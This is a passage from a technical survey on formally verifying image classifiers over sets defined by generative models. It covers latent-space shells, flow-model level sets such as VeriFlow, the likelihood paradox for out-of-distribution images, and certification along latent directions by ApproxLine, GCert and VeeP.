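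The squared length of a random latent vector is the sum of the squares of its d coordinates, and each square averages 1, so the length is usually close to √d. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) gives a closer approximation of the average length, √(d − ½), which is 22.6 for 512 dimensions. The length varies little around this value, so nearly all random vectors lie in a thin shell. Probability density is higher near the origin than in the shell, but *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) explains that the region near the origin has too little volume for this to matter.

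In 512 dimensions, the probability that a random vector falls inside a ball of radius 5 is therefore about 3 × 10⁻²³².

The box behaves differently because it limits each coordinate separately. If p is the probability that one coordinate lies between −c and c, the box contains a fraction pᵈ of the distribution in d dimensions. For c = 3, p is 0.9973, so the box contains 99.5% of the distribution in two dimensions but only 25% in 512.

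| Latent dimensions | Box, c = 3 | Ball, radius 3 | Box, c = 5 | Ball, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 65.8% | 99.9995% | 99.8% |
| 512 | 25% | practically 0 | 99.97% | practically 0 |

Toledo and colleagues used boxes only because the tools do not accept the non-linear constraint that defines a ball. With boxes, most of their claim still holds, since a box with c = 5 contains 99.97% of the distribution even in 512 dimensions. The claim also holds for the clothing experiment, which uses c = 3 in two dimensions. But an engineer who used c = 3 with a 512-dimensional model would leave out three quarters of the images that the model normally generates.

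Most of a larger box's volume lies outside the shell. In 512 dimensions, a point chosen uniformly at random from the box with c = 3 has a length of about 39, and the corners have a length of 68. With c = 5, these lengths are 65 and 113. The decoder saw almost no vectors this long in training, so nothing ensures that it turns them into realistic images. An attack may find its counterexample outside the shell, and a verifier may fail to prove a property that holds for every vector in the shell.

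The CIT4DNN test generator, described by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, accounts for the shell by converting a chosen share of the distribution into an inner and an outer radius and keeping the latent vectors between them. A verifier that accepts only boxes cannot use such a shell. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) also points out that a latent vector of the right length may not produce a plausible image. For example, a vector with one entry of 22.6 and 511 zeros has the right length but looks nothing like a random draw. Flow models offer another way to fix the probability of the verified set.

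### Real images that the decoder cannot make

All these percentages describe images that M makes from random vectors. The share of real images that a proof covers is a different number. Let S be the set of images M(z) for all z in the box, and let r be the probability that a random real image belongs to S. If a verifier proves the property over S, the share of real images that violate it is at most

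1 − r.

For the clothing decoder, r is practically zero. Its images form a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions, and clothes vary in many more than two ways, so a photograph would almost never match one of them exactly. The bound is then about 1, so the proof guarantees nothing about real photographs. Increasing c from 3 to 5 extends the surface but leaves r practically zero.

A counterexample can be useful even when r is tiny, because an engineer can look at the image and decide whether it matters. DFV is therefore more useful for falsification than for verification, at least with decoders as small as this one.

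A proof could reach real images if it also covered a margin around the generated ones:

for all z in [−c, c]ᵈ and all x with |xᵢ − M(z)ᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i: Q(N(x)).

Letting each pixel of a generated image vary by up to ε extends the input set to every photograph within that margin of some generated image. An engineer could estimate the share of photographs covered by taking new ones and searching for a latent vector that reproduces each closely enough. But the verifier would have to handle 784 additional variables, one per pixel. If the decoder produces blurred images, ε would also have to be large enough to cover the difference between a patterned shirt and its smooth copy. With a margin that wide, the set would again include a lot of noise, and the property would probably fail on some of it.

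A larger generative model would raise r, but it could still miss rare images. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) proves a limit on models that turn normally distributed latent vectors into data. The probability that a model's output lies more than a distance t from its average, in any given direction, is at most 2·exp(−t²/C²) for some constant C. This bound falls very quickly as t grows, and neither more training data nor a larger network removes the limit. In one test, GANs trained on 10,000 points from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, matched the centre well but generated no outliers.

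This theorem does not rule out a good model of images, because pixel values are bounded and so cannot be extreme in this sense. The test still shows that a generative model can match typical data closely but leave out rare cases.

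## Verifying over the most probable images with a flow model

The decoders that Toledo and colleagues used have far fewer latent entries than an image has pixels, so they can exactly reproduce hardly any real photographs. Flow models avoid this problem because they are reversible, so every array of pixels has a latent vector. They also give each array a probability density. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) uses that density to choose which images a proof covers. An engineer picks a share q, such as 90%, and the verifier checks the property on the images with the highest density that together hold that share of the model's probability.

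### From a density threshold to a ball of latent vectors

Let F be the map from a latent vector z to an image x, and let p_B be the density of the latent vectors. Written without logarithms, the density formula for flow models is

p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F⁻¹ at x. In most flow models its determinant differs from image to image, so an image can have a high density either because its latent vector is probable or because the determinant is large there.

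VeriFlow allows only maps whose determinant has the same absolute value C everywhere. Then p(x) = C · p_B(F⁻¹(x)), so an image exceeds a density threshold t exactly when its latent vector exceeds t/C:

{x : p(x) > t} = F({z : p_B(z) > t/C}).

The set on the left is an upper density level set. An engineer can therefore select the densest images by selecting the densest latent vectors. This is easy if p_B depends only on the length of z and decreases with it, because the densest latent vectors then form a ball around the origin. For a share q, r(q) is the radius of the ball that contains a random latent vector with probability q.

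With the usual Gaussian distribution, the ball is round and its constraint, Σ zᵢ² < r², is quadratic. The tools that Toledo and colleagues used do not accept such a constraint. VeriFlow instead measures length as the sum of absolute values, Σ |zᵢ|, which gives a ball with flat faces. With one extra variable uᵢ per entry, linear constraints describe it (up to its boundary):

uᵢ ≥ zᵢ, uᵢ ≥ −zᵢ, and u₁ + … + u_d ≤ r.

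For a 784-pixel image of a digit, this takes 1,569 constraints. Measuring length by the largest absolute entry instead would give a box, which is even simpler.

### Layers that are both reversible and piecewise affine

Verifiers based on linear arithmetic, such as Marabou, also need F to be piecewise affine. This means that the latent space divides into regions, and within each region F is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Ordinary ReLU networks are piecewise affine but usually not reversible. An additive coupling layer is both. It splits its input into two parts, a and b, and returns

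a′ = a, b′ = b + m(a),

where m is a ReLU network of any design. To undo the layer, a program computes m(a′) and subtracts it from b′, so m itself need not be reversible. The matrix of derivatives is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1 whatever m has learned.

A single layer leaves *a* unchanged. VeriFlow therefore stacks several layers and, between them, mixes the entries with reversible matrices. Each matrix is fixed after training, so its determinant is the same for every image.

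The constant determinant limits what the model can learn. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* that flows with a constant determinant cannot approximate every distribution, however large they are, and that the learned density has exactly as many peaks as the latent density. If the data form two separate clusters and the latent density has one peak, a thin bridge of high density remains between the clusters. A flow trained on all ten digits could therefore rate some pictures halfway between a 4 and a 9 as highly probable.

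Draxler and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to learn the distribution of latent lengths instead of fixing it, which VeriFlow supports. The other is to give the latent density several peaks, in which case the verifier would have to check several regions instead of a single ball. In their digit tests, Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a separate flow for each digit, which avoids bridges between digits but not between, for example, two styles of writing a 7.

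### How well the flow fits handwritten digits

Because the flow is reversible, it is easy to check the fit by running real images backwards through it and comparing their latent vectors with the distribution that the model assumes. Abu Zaid and colleagues first compared the vectors' lengths using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the digit 0 it was 0.0375, so at any radius the share of real zeros inside the ball differed from the model's share by less than 4 percentage points. A gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.152). Results for the other digits were similar, though some failed the test.

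They then tested whether the latent vectors point equally often in all directions, as the model assumes, and the vectors failed. Positive and negative signs were balanced in only about half of the 784 entries, and a test of the remaining symmetry gave a p-value numerically indistinguishable from 0.

Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the learned level sets contain the true ones and probably some unreal images. The learned sets probably do include unreal images, because the ball extends in some directions that real zeros avoid. But the tests do not show that the learned sets contain the true ones. The matching lengths mean that the ball holds about the right share of real zeros, which may not be the most typical ones.

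### One proof in place of many

Local robustness normally requires a separate proof for each image. With a flow model, one property can cover the whole level set:

for all z in the ball and all x′ within distance ε of F(z): the classifier gives x′ and F(z) the same label.

By the paper's definition, this set contains a share q of the data, so q = 0.01 selects the densest 1% of images. One passage contradicts this definition by giving the share as 1 − q, which would be 99%.

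Abu Zaid and colleagues tested the property on a two-layer digit classifier with 91% accuracy, using a flow for the digit 0 with one coupling block. With ε = 0.001, Marabou proved the property in 3.7 seconds. Proving robustness one image at a time took longer than this after about 170 images with Marabou, or 160 with ABCrown, a second verifier that could not process the combined property. With ε = 0.1, the classifier was not robust, and the combined search for a counterexample was faster than checking images individually after 23 images with Marabou and 7 with ABCrown.

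These times are for a much smaller set than the one intended. Marabou behaved erratically when given several networks at once, so Abu Zaid and colleagues restricted z to a small box that held less than 1% of the level set. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit, and they estimate that one proof over the full set could be faster than separate proofs once more than 20% of those images are checked. But if the box holds less than 1% of the probability, fewer than ten of the images would fall inside it, and separate proofs for ten images take about 0.2 seconds. The ε used is also small. A change of 0.001 to a pixel is less than an ordinary image file can store, because one grey level is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

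A proof over the full set could take far longer. In an earlier version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) varied the size of the latent set for digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. As the set grew, Marabou's running time rose steeply and reached the 200-second limit on a set that ERAN, which over-approximates, handled in 20 milliseconds. ERAN's method could not represent the flat-faced ball exactly, so these proofs also covered only part of the level set.

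### Counterexamples from the corners of the ball

The earlier version also compares counterexamples found with and without a flow. Abu Zaid and colleagues used Marabou to check whether the classifier is always confident when it labels an image a 7, or in a second test an 8. Without a flow, Marabou returned noise. When they used the flow to restrict the search to the densest 1% of images, Marabou returned pictures that resembled a 7 and an 8.

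However, solvers tend to return extreme points of the set they search, and Abu Zaid and colleagues found that such points often gave unrealistic images, even within the densest 1%. This happens because the extreme points of the ball are its corners, which are unlike anything the flow received in training. Suppose the latent vector has 100 Laplace-distributed entries, each typically about 1 in size. The lengths then cluster around 100, and the ball for q = 0.01 has a radius of about 78. At a corner of this ball, one entry is about 78 and the other 99 are zero.

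They obtained better images with a log-normal distribution of lengths, which is much more spread out. The ball for q = 0.01 then lies further inside the region where most latent vectors fall. The corners are still odd vectors, but the entry at a corner is about 31 times the typical size instead of 78. This distribution also breaks the rule that density must fall with length, but only within 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the origin, which is too small a region to matter.

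### Foreign images with a higher density

VeriFlow assumes that images with a high density under its flow model are relevant. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this is often false. They trained Glow, a flow model, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then computed the density of house-number photographs. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the density of a typical house-number photograph is about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

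A model trained on clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density (1.83 bits) than clothing (2.96 bits). But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers, so the effect did not occur in reverse. The CIFAR-10 model gave single-colour images the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits.

In Glow the determinant varies between images, and it was this term that raised the density of the house numbers. VeriFlow's constant determinant might therefore seem to be a cure. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow with a constant determinant, the house numbers still came out ahead. They explain this with an approximation for two collections that have the same average image. The average log density of the foreign images minus that of the model's own is roughly

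½ · Tr[H · (Σ_foreign − Σ_own)],

where H contains the second derivatives of the log density at the average image, each Σ is the covariance matrix of a collection's pixels, and Tr adds up the diagonal. If the latent log density curves downwards, as it does for a Gaussian or Laplace distribution, a collection with less variance gets the higher density. This holds for any trained weights. House numbers have about the same average as CIFAR-10 and less variance in every colour channel.

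This derivation does not cover VeriFlow, because its log-normal lengths do not meet the condition on curvature. The risk remains, however, because the score in a flow with a constant determinant depends only on where an image lands in latent space (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025, *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*). Any foreign image with a short latent vector is therefore inside the ball.

### Why density and relevance come apart

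Better training would not necessarily help. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). For the model's own distribution P, a foreign distribution Q and the learned density p,

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is, and KL measures how badly p fits a distribution. Even if p fits P perfectly, so that KL(P‖p) is zero, the left side is negative when P is varied enough compared with Q, which means that simple foreign images have a higher average density than images from P.

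Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that nearly all of a distribution's samples can fall outside its region of highest density, as with the thin shell of Gaussian latent vectors. They propose accepting images whose density is close to the usual value for training images and rejecting those whose density is unusually high or unusually low.

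Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain why the models hardly ever generate the foreign images to which they give such high density. Probability is density times volume, so a very dense region can still hold almost no probability if it is thin enough. In their example, a three-dimensional density has two parts. One is a flat disc of width σ and thickness ε that holds nearly all the probability. The other is a needle of length σ and thickness ε that holds a tiny probability δ. The needle is denser than the disc whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. If δ is one in a million and ε is a billionth of σ, the needle is a thousand times as dense as the disc, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

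On this account, simple images can have high density even though the model's distribution extends in few directions around them. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image only if its density is high and the distribution also extends in many directions around it. They score detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a single score, this is the probability that a random image of the kind the model was trained on scores higher than a random image of another kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, the second condition raised the AUC from 0.063 to 0.936. For photographs of faces, the AUC reached only 0.655. VeriFlow could not easily adopt this condition, because the number of directions is not a linear function of the latent vector.

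Part of the problem may be that training flow models on pixels favours generic low-level regularities, as Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues note. They also note that flows trained on another network's features detect anomalies much better. Such a flow generates features instead of images, so it cannot simply replace VeriFlow's generator. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, instead blame the single peak of the usual latent distribution. Using several peaks lowered the density the model assigned to foreign images in the two pairs of datasets they tried.

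Density also depends on how a file stores brightness. Kamkari and colleagues cite an argument by Le Lan and Dinh that a reversible change of coordinates can alter which images have the highest density. For example, changing the brightness curve leaves every image recognisable but multiplies each image's density by a different factor. *Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, therefore warns that even a perfect density estimate does not guarantee good anomaly detection.

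### Recent attempts at a repair

Kim and Yoon compared several remedies on the same type of flow. The table gives the AUC for four pairs of datasets, with the training set named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Clothing, digits | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.979 |
| Typicality of latent vector | 0.934 | 0.378 | 0.207 | 0.006 |
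| Density after added noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Density of the noise alone | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

Typicality corrected the best-known failure but did worse than density on the other three pairs. The results also depend on the flow and on how the images are prepared. Density alone separated clothing from digits fairly well here (0.880), whereas Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.073 for the same pair.

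The last three rows come from Kim and Yoon's own method. It uses a second network, already trained on ImageNet, to measure how similar an image is to the flow's training images. It adds more noise to less similar images and then computes their density. The method worked just as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image, so almost all of the information came from the similarity score. When Kim and Yoon replaced this score with an artificially weak one that had an AUC of 0.76, adding the flow's density raised the AUC to between 0.78 and 0.82. The method therefore detects foreign images well but does not repair the density that VeriFlow uses.

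Newer kinds of flow have the same weakness. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and Svendsen, 2026) found it in models that generate speech by moving samples along a continuous path.

### What recalibration can correct

Abu Zaid and colleagues propose correcting the radius when the lengths of real latent vectors differ moderately from the model's assumption. The engineer runs held-out images backwards through the flow and chooses the radius that encloses a share q of the resulting latent vectors. The set is still a ball, so the constraints have the same form. Proving the property over this ball then implies that at most about 1 − q of real images violate it, provided they come from the same source as the held-out ones.

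However, recalibration does not resolve Nalisnick and colleagues' objection. It changes only the radius, so it cannot remove foreign images that lie closer to the centre than the real ones. Kim and Yoon's AUC of 0.026 is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image has a higher density than a random house number. If a level set holds 90% of CIFAR-10 and excludes a share s of the house numbers, every image inside it has a higher density than every image outside, so 0.9 · s can be at most 0.026 and s must be less than 3%. The set would therefore contain over 97% of the house numbers, however carefully the engineer had calibrated it.

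A proof over a set that includes foreign images is still sound, but it is harder to obtain because the property must hold for those images too. A counterexample may also be an image that the system will never receive. The model almost never generates foreign images, so a tester who draws random samples will rarely encounter them, but a verifier must cover every point in the set, however improbable the region around it.

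The set also leaves out the share 1 − q of real images with the lowest density. In Guth and colleagues' measurements, the lowest-density images were heavily textured photographs. If the classifier has trouble with gravel or foliage, a proof over the 90% of images with the highest density may not cover those failures.

Abu Zaid and colleagues argue that a proof over a recalibrated set is stronger than a check of the held-out images, because it also covers infinitely many variants of them. This is true, but a program can check the held-out images one by one without a flow model. The flow model adds only the other images in the ball, and the argument for their relevance is that they have high density under the model.

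The digit experiments may be less exposed to this problem than these examples suggest, because digits are simple images. Kamkari and colleagues' flow for digits separated them perfectly from clothing, but less well from characters in other alphabets, with an AUC of 0.796. Images even simpler than digits, such as a blank square or a very faint stroke, are more likely to be wrongly included among the most probable images. The validation in *VeriFlow* compares each flow only with images of its own digit. An engineer could extend it with little effort by running blank images, faint strokes and images from other datasets backwards through the flow and counting how many land inside the ball.

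## Certifying a classifier against learned changes to one image

A proof over all the images that a flow model rates as probable must also cover any foreign images that it rates as probable. An engineer can avoid much of this problem by starting from one photograph and one realistic change to it, such as a turn of the head. Local robustness doesn't cover changes this large, so several researchers have used a generative model to describe the change, then tried to prove that the predicted class stays the same throughout.

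### Bounding the output along a line of faces

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, built a verifier called ApproxLine for this purpose. To describe a turning head, they encode a photograph and its mirror image, which gives two latent vectors e₁ and e₂, and take every point on the straight line between them:

e(α) = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), for 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The decoder turns these points into faces at intermediate angles. The network under verification detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", and the property to verify is that its predictions stay the same at every α.

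Many verifiers enclose the images in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. A set that includes both end images therefore also includes their pixel-by-pixel average, a double exposure of a face looking both ways. The proof fails if the detector gets this picture wrong, even though its answer there is irrelevant. None of the three convex methods in the experiments produced a proof.

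ApproxLine follows the line itself. Because the decoder is piecewise affine, a straight segment bends only where a ReLU switches on or off. Each layer can add bends, and the number of straight pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a path in two dimensions through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). A ReLU layer bends the first and third segments where their first coordinate crosses zero, so four segments become six. ApproxLine then replaces the first five, which are short and close together, with a box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5), which can be stored as two corners. The box contains all five segments, so the proof remains sound.

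If the detector's answer changes somewhere along the line, ApproxLine can still bound the share of the line on which it stays the same. Each segment has a weight equal to its share of the original line, and a box gets the total weight of the segments it replaces. If s is the weight of the exact segments with the right answer, then

s + (weight of boxes entirely right) ≤ share ≤ s + (weight of boxes at least partly right).

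In the example, the box has a weight of 0.6 and lies entirely on the right side, so the share is at least 0.6. Unlike an estimate from random samples, these bounds are certain. But they apply to a point chosen uniformly between e₁ and e₂, and equal steps in latent space may not turn the head by equal angles. A share of 97% therefore doesn't mean that the detector is right at 97% of head angles, let alone for 97% of the people it will be used on.

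The main experiment used CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels, a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a detector with 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, the upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the computation took under 30 seconds. Tracking every segment exactly often exhausted the memory. For one turning head, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay constant. Mirman and colleagues also added a "moustache" vector, computed from 80,000 training images, to another face, and 30 attributes stayed constant. However, the detector's output remained "no beard" on only between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

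Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) presented a later version, GenProve, in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*. Hanspal and Lomuscio, who set out to reduce the computation such proofs need, report that GenProve proved the property outright in 23.8% of cases for a model with 64,000 activations.

### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio split the classifier after one of its later layers. (An LVM, or latent variable model, is a model such as a VAE or GAN.) The first part of the classifier turns an image into features, and the second turns the features into a label. A reversible "encoding head" maps the features to a latent vector. To check a set of latent vectors, the verifier runs this head backwards to get features, then applies the second part of the classifier. The proof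 doesn't use a decoder, although one is still needed to train the latent space and to turn counterexamples into pictures.

The paper defines three kinds of latent set. A segment joins the encodings of two images, an axis varies one coordinate trained to represent a particular change, and a region lets every coordinate vary by up to ε. The table shows how many of 100 segment queries were proved, with ranges where the experiments used several decoders or split the classifier in several places.

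| Images and classifier | Decoder in front | Encoding head | Time per proof with encoding head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 64 × 64, 6,000 ReLUs | 0–64 | 88–99 | 0.4–2.7 s |
| Faces, 128 × 128, 72,000 ReLUs | 0–66 | 95–96 | 0.4–1.9 s |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | not run | 94–96 | 2.1–3.8 s |
| Traffic signs, MobileNetV2 | not run | 93 | 2.1 s |
| 3D objects, ResNet18 | not run | 92–94 | 1.9–4.7 s |

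With a decoder in front, successful proofs took 7 to 35 seconds on average, and no proof succeeded with the largest decoder. The encoding head speeds up verification, but it also changes the set being checked, and the new set can be easier to verify by construction. On the smaller faces, the verifier found counterexamples for 39 of 100 head turns with the smallest decoder, and for only one with the latest split. That split left only 64 activations in the proof. If it had left none, the rest of the computation would have been linear, and every point on a straight segment between two feature vectors with the same label would have had that label too. The 99 proofs therefore provide little evidence about how the earlier layers respond to a turning head.

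Real photographs of the intermediate poses may also lie off the segment. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured their distance from it for images whose pose they controlled, and it was small in most cases but not zero. Covering those images would require a margin around the segment, but the verifier succeeded on regions only up to ε = 0.01, and on fewer than 10% of queries.

The counterexamples also need checking. Only 34% of the face counterexamples still fooled the classifier after decoding, compared with 85% of those for traffic signs. A short search nearby found a valid replacement for every face counterexample that failed this check.

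### Training the generator to fit the verifier

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, keep the generator in the proof but retrain it. They object that a face may change gender as GenProve turns it, and that a line from an image to a copy rotated by 30° may pass through one rotated by 90°. Their program, GCert, aims for independence, where moving along one latent direction changes only one thing, and continuity, where the image changes gradually with the distance moved.

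GCert computes its directions from J, the matrix of derivatives of the generated pixels with respect to the latent vector. A small step v in latent space changes the image by about Jv, so the matrix JᵀJ determines which steps have a large effect. GCert filters noise out of JᵀJ and extracts the main directions, which are perpendicular to each other. There are about 35 for high-resolution faces. To change only the eyes, GCert adjusts a direction so that the pixels outside the eye region hardly change.

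For continuity, Yuan and colleagues add a term to the generator's training. They pick two random latent vectors z₀ and z₁ and a point z_λ that lies a share λ of the way between them. With an apparent sign error in the printed formula corrected, training then reduces

‖G(z_λ) − [λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀)]‖.

This pulls the intermediate images towards a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two end images, the double exposure that Mirman and colleagues wanted to avoid. The generator's ordinary training pulls them back towards realistic images, so their quality depends on the balance between these two effects.

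The altered images now correspond to one segment, which a verifier can track exactly if the generator is piecewise affine. Yuan and colleagues call the result sound and complete, meaning that the segment includes every altered image and nothing else. However, they count an image as altered only if the generator makes it by moving along the chosen direction, so the segment may not include a real photograph of the same person with closed eyes.

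On MNIST, GCert gave exact answers for four classifiers with three to six layers, in under four seconds per image. The least robust classifier kept its label up to an average rotation of 41°, and one trained on rotated, shifted and resized digits kept its label up to 90°. For 100 pairs of CelebA faces, a face-recognition network gave the same answer on at least 97.6% of the line between the two faces when the head turned. When the eyes closed or glasses appeared, the share was between 60.3% and 69.7%.

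They also tested a steering network on 500 road images of 256 by 128 pixels, using a verifier that over-approximates. The verifier proved that the steering decision stays the same for 97.5% of the images in light rain and 70.9% in heavy rain, and for 96.2% in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. Some of the failed proofs may be due to the over-approximation rather than the network.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a conditional VAE that receives the original image x as well as a latent vector, so the latent vector only has to describe the change. Their set is

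S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},

where the networks μ and σ set the centre and spread for each image. Earlier theory by Wong and Kolter shows that, if training goes well enough, a real altered version of x is very likely to be within a small distance β of some image in such a set. This connects the set to real images, which GCert's definition does not, but a proof over S(x) still leaves the gap β uncovered.

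Wu and colleagues also keep the sigmoid that Toledo and colleagues replaced with a ramp. Their verifier encloses the sigmoid curve between straight lines. If it finds a counterexample that exists only because the lines are too loose, it tightens them around that point and tries again. The verifier proved more than earlier ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with changes such as blur, brightness and fog.

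### Changes that a formula can describe

Changes to brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness need no generative model, because a formula gives the new pixel values exactly. In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022), Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen present VeeP, a verifier for these changes. They write f(x, δ) for the image x after a change of size δ, and VeeP looks for the largest δ up to which the label provably stays the same.

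An ordinary verifier usually can't prove the whole range at once, so VeeP splits it into steps. Because the proof fails if a step is too large and small steps waste time, VeeP fits two curves to the results of the previous steps. One predicts how much of the range the verifier will prove per second, using the form a·δ·exp(−bδ), and the other predicts whether the proof will succeed. Among the steps that should succeed, VeeP picks the one predicted to prove the most range per second.

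Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report that VeeP verifies 96% of the "maximally certifiable neighborhoods" within 29 minutes on average, compared with 73% in 58 minutes for earlier ways of splitting. Both percentages are average shares of the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified one that a grid search could find, not shares of images. VeeP's average share of that distance over which it proved the label constant ranged from 100% for brightness on several networks to 78% for hue on ImageNet.

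The largest network in the experiments, a version of AlexNet, had 600,000 neurons, about six times as many as ApproxLine's decoder and detector together. VeeP can handle it partly because the formula adds only a simple layer in front of the classifier, whereas a learned change adds a whole generator. A change of hue also alters only hue, although the label can still change in tasks where colour determines the class, such as telling a red traffic light from a green one. No comparable formula can turn a head in a photograph, because the photograph does not show the far side of the face.

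### Vision-language models

The classifiers so far are all types that predate 2020. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers a newer type, which maps images and text to vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space. It can classify an image by choosing the label whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The paper uses text prompts to describe a change, instead of training a generator, which would need enough images of that change. It then directly computes how far the change can go before the prediction switches.

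The simplest case shows why no search is necessary. Let e be the image's embedding, d the direction of the change, w_y the text embedding of the current label y, and w_j that of another label j. After a change of size t, the model still prefers y if

(e + t·d) · (w_y − w_j) > 0 for every other label j.

Each condition is linear in t, so a single division gives the value of t at which it fails. The calculation leaves out the layers that turned the photograph into e, so it does not show that a photograph of the same scene in snow would have an embedding near e + t·d. The proof using the encoding head has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it includes at least some of the classifier's layers.

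### Whether a direction changes only what its name says

Latent directions usually get their names from labels. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) trains a linear classifier to separate the StyleGAN2 vectors of faces with and without an attribute, and uses the direction perpendicular to the boundary to edit that attribute. If the bearded men in the data are also older, the "beard" direction is likely to age the face as well. Moderate steps along a direction gave controlled edits, but larger ones visibly distorted the face.

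GCert's perpendicular directions change the pixels in unrelated ways, but a single direction can still both age a face and add glasses. The matrix J also describes the generator only near the starting image, while the segment may run far from it. Yuan and colleagues measured independence only for geometric changes, for example by checking that rotating an object did not change its size or position. For facial features, the main paper shows example pictures.

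Hanspal and Lomuscio compared how strongly the right latent coordinate and the wrong ones responded to a known change. Without labels in training, they responded about equally. Training with labels separated the responses well, but in larger latent spaces it became harder to get both this separation and good reconstructions.

A direction that mixes two attributes can make a successful proof misleading. Suppose a classifier's score for the right label is 1 − 2m + 2a, where m is the amount of moustache and a is the apparent age, both between 0 and 1, and the classifier is correct when the score is positive. If a "moustache" direction raises m and a equally from 0, the score stays at 1 and the verifier certifies the classifier along that direction. If m rises while a stays at 0, the classifier is wrong from m = 0.5 onwards, and the score falls to −1 at m = 1. The classifier is therefore not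 robust to moustaches, even though the proof is correct for the line it covers.

A failed proof is ambiguous for the same reason. Men with moustaches often have beards, so the moustache vector in Mirman and colleagues' experiment may have added a beard as well. If so, the detector correctly stopped classifying images as "no beard" on the remaining 16.5% of the line. Mirman and colleagues point out that a trusted generator can be used to test a detector, or a trusted detector to test a generator, but if neither is trusted, the result shows only whether the two agree. Wu and colleagues suggest looking at the counterexample to decide which network is at fault, but a successful proof doesn't produce a counterexample.

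A direction may also change the image too little. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that if a decoder cannot render an attribute, the classifier may wrongly appear unaffected by it during verification. For example, if a blurry decoder leaves out glasses, it would be easy to "prove" that glasses do not affect the classifier.

Complete separation is not always desirable either. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) used a generator trained to separate age, pose, hair colour, lighting and expression, and made over 120,000 face images that vary one attribute at a time. These images help identify which attribute a network reacts to. But people's hair often turns grey as they age, so a proof about age with hair colour fixed leaves out much of what a camera will record.

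Before relying on a certificate, an engineer could sample images along the line and ask people what has changed and whether the label still applies, much as Riccio and Tonella did with test images. This would expose many directions that mix attributes, but would not extend the proof to the separate changes. To cover those, the set must let each attribute vary on its own, and extra dimensions add a lot of computation even when formulas describe them. On one CIFAR-10 network, VeeP took 8 minutes on one GPU for brightness, but 73 minutes on eight GPUs for brightness and contrast together.

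## Proving that a camera-guided aircraft stays on the runway

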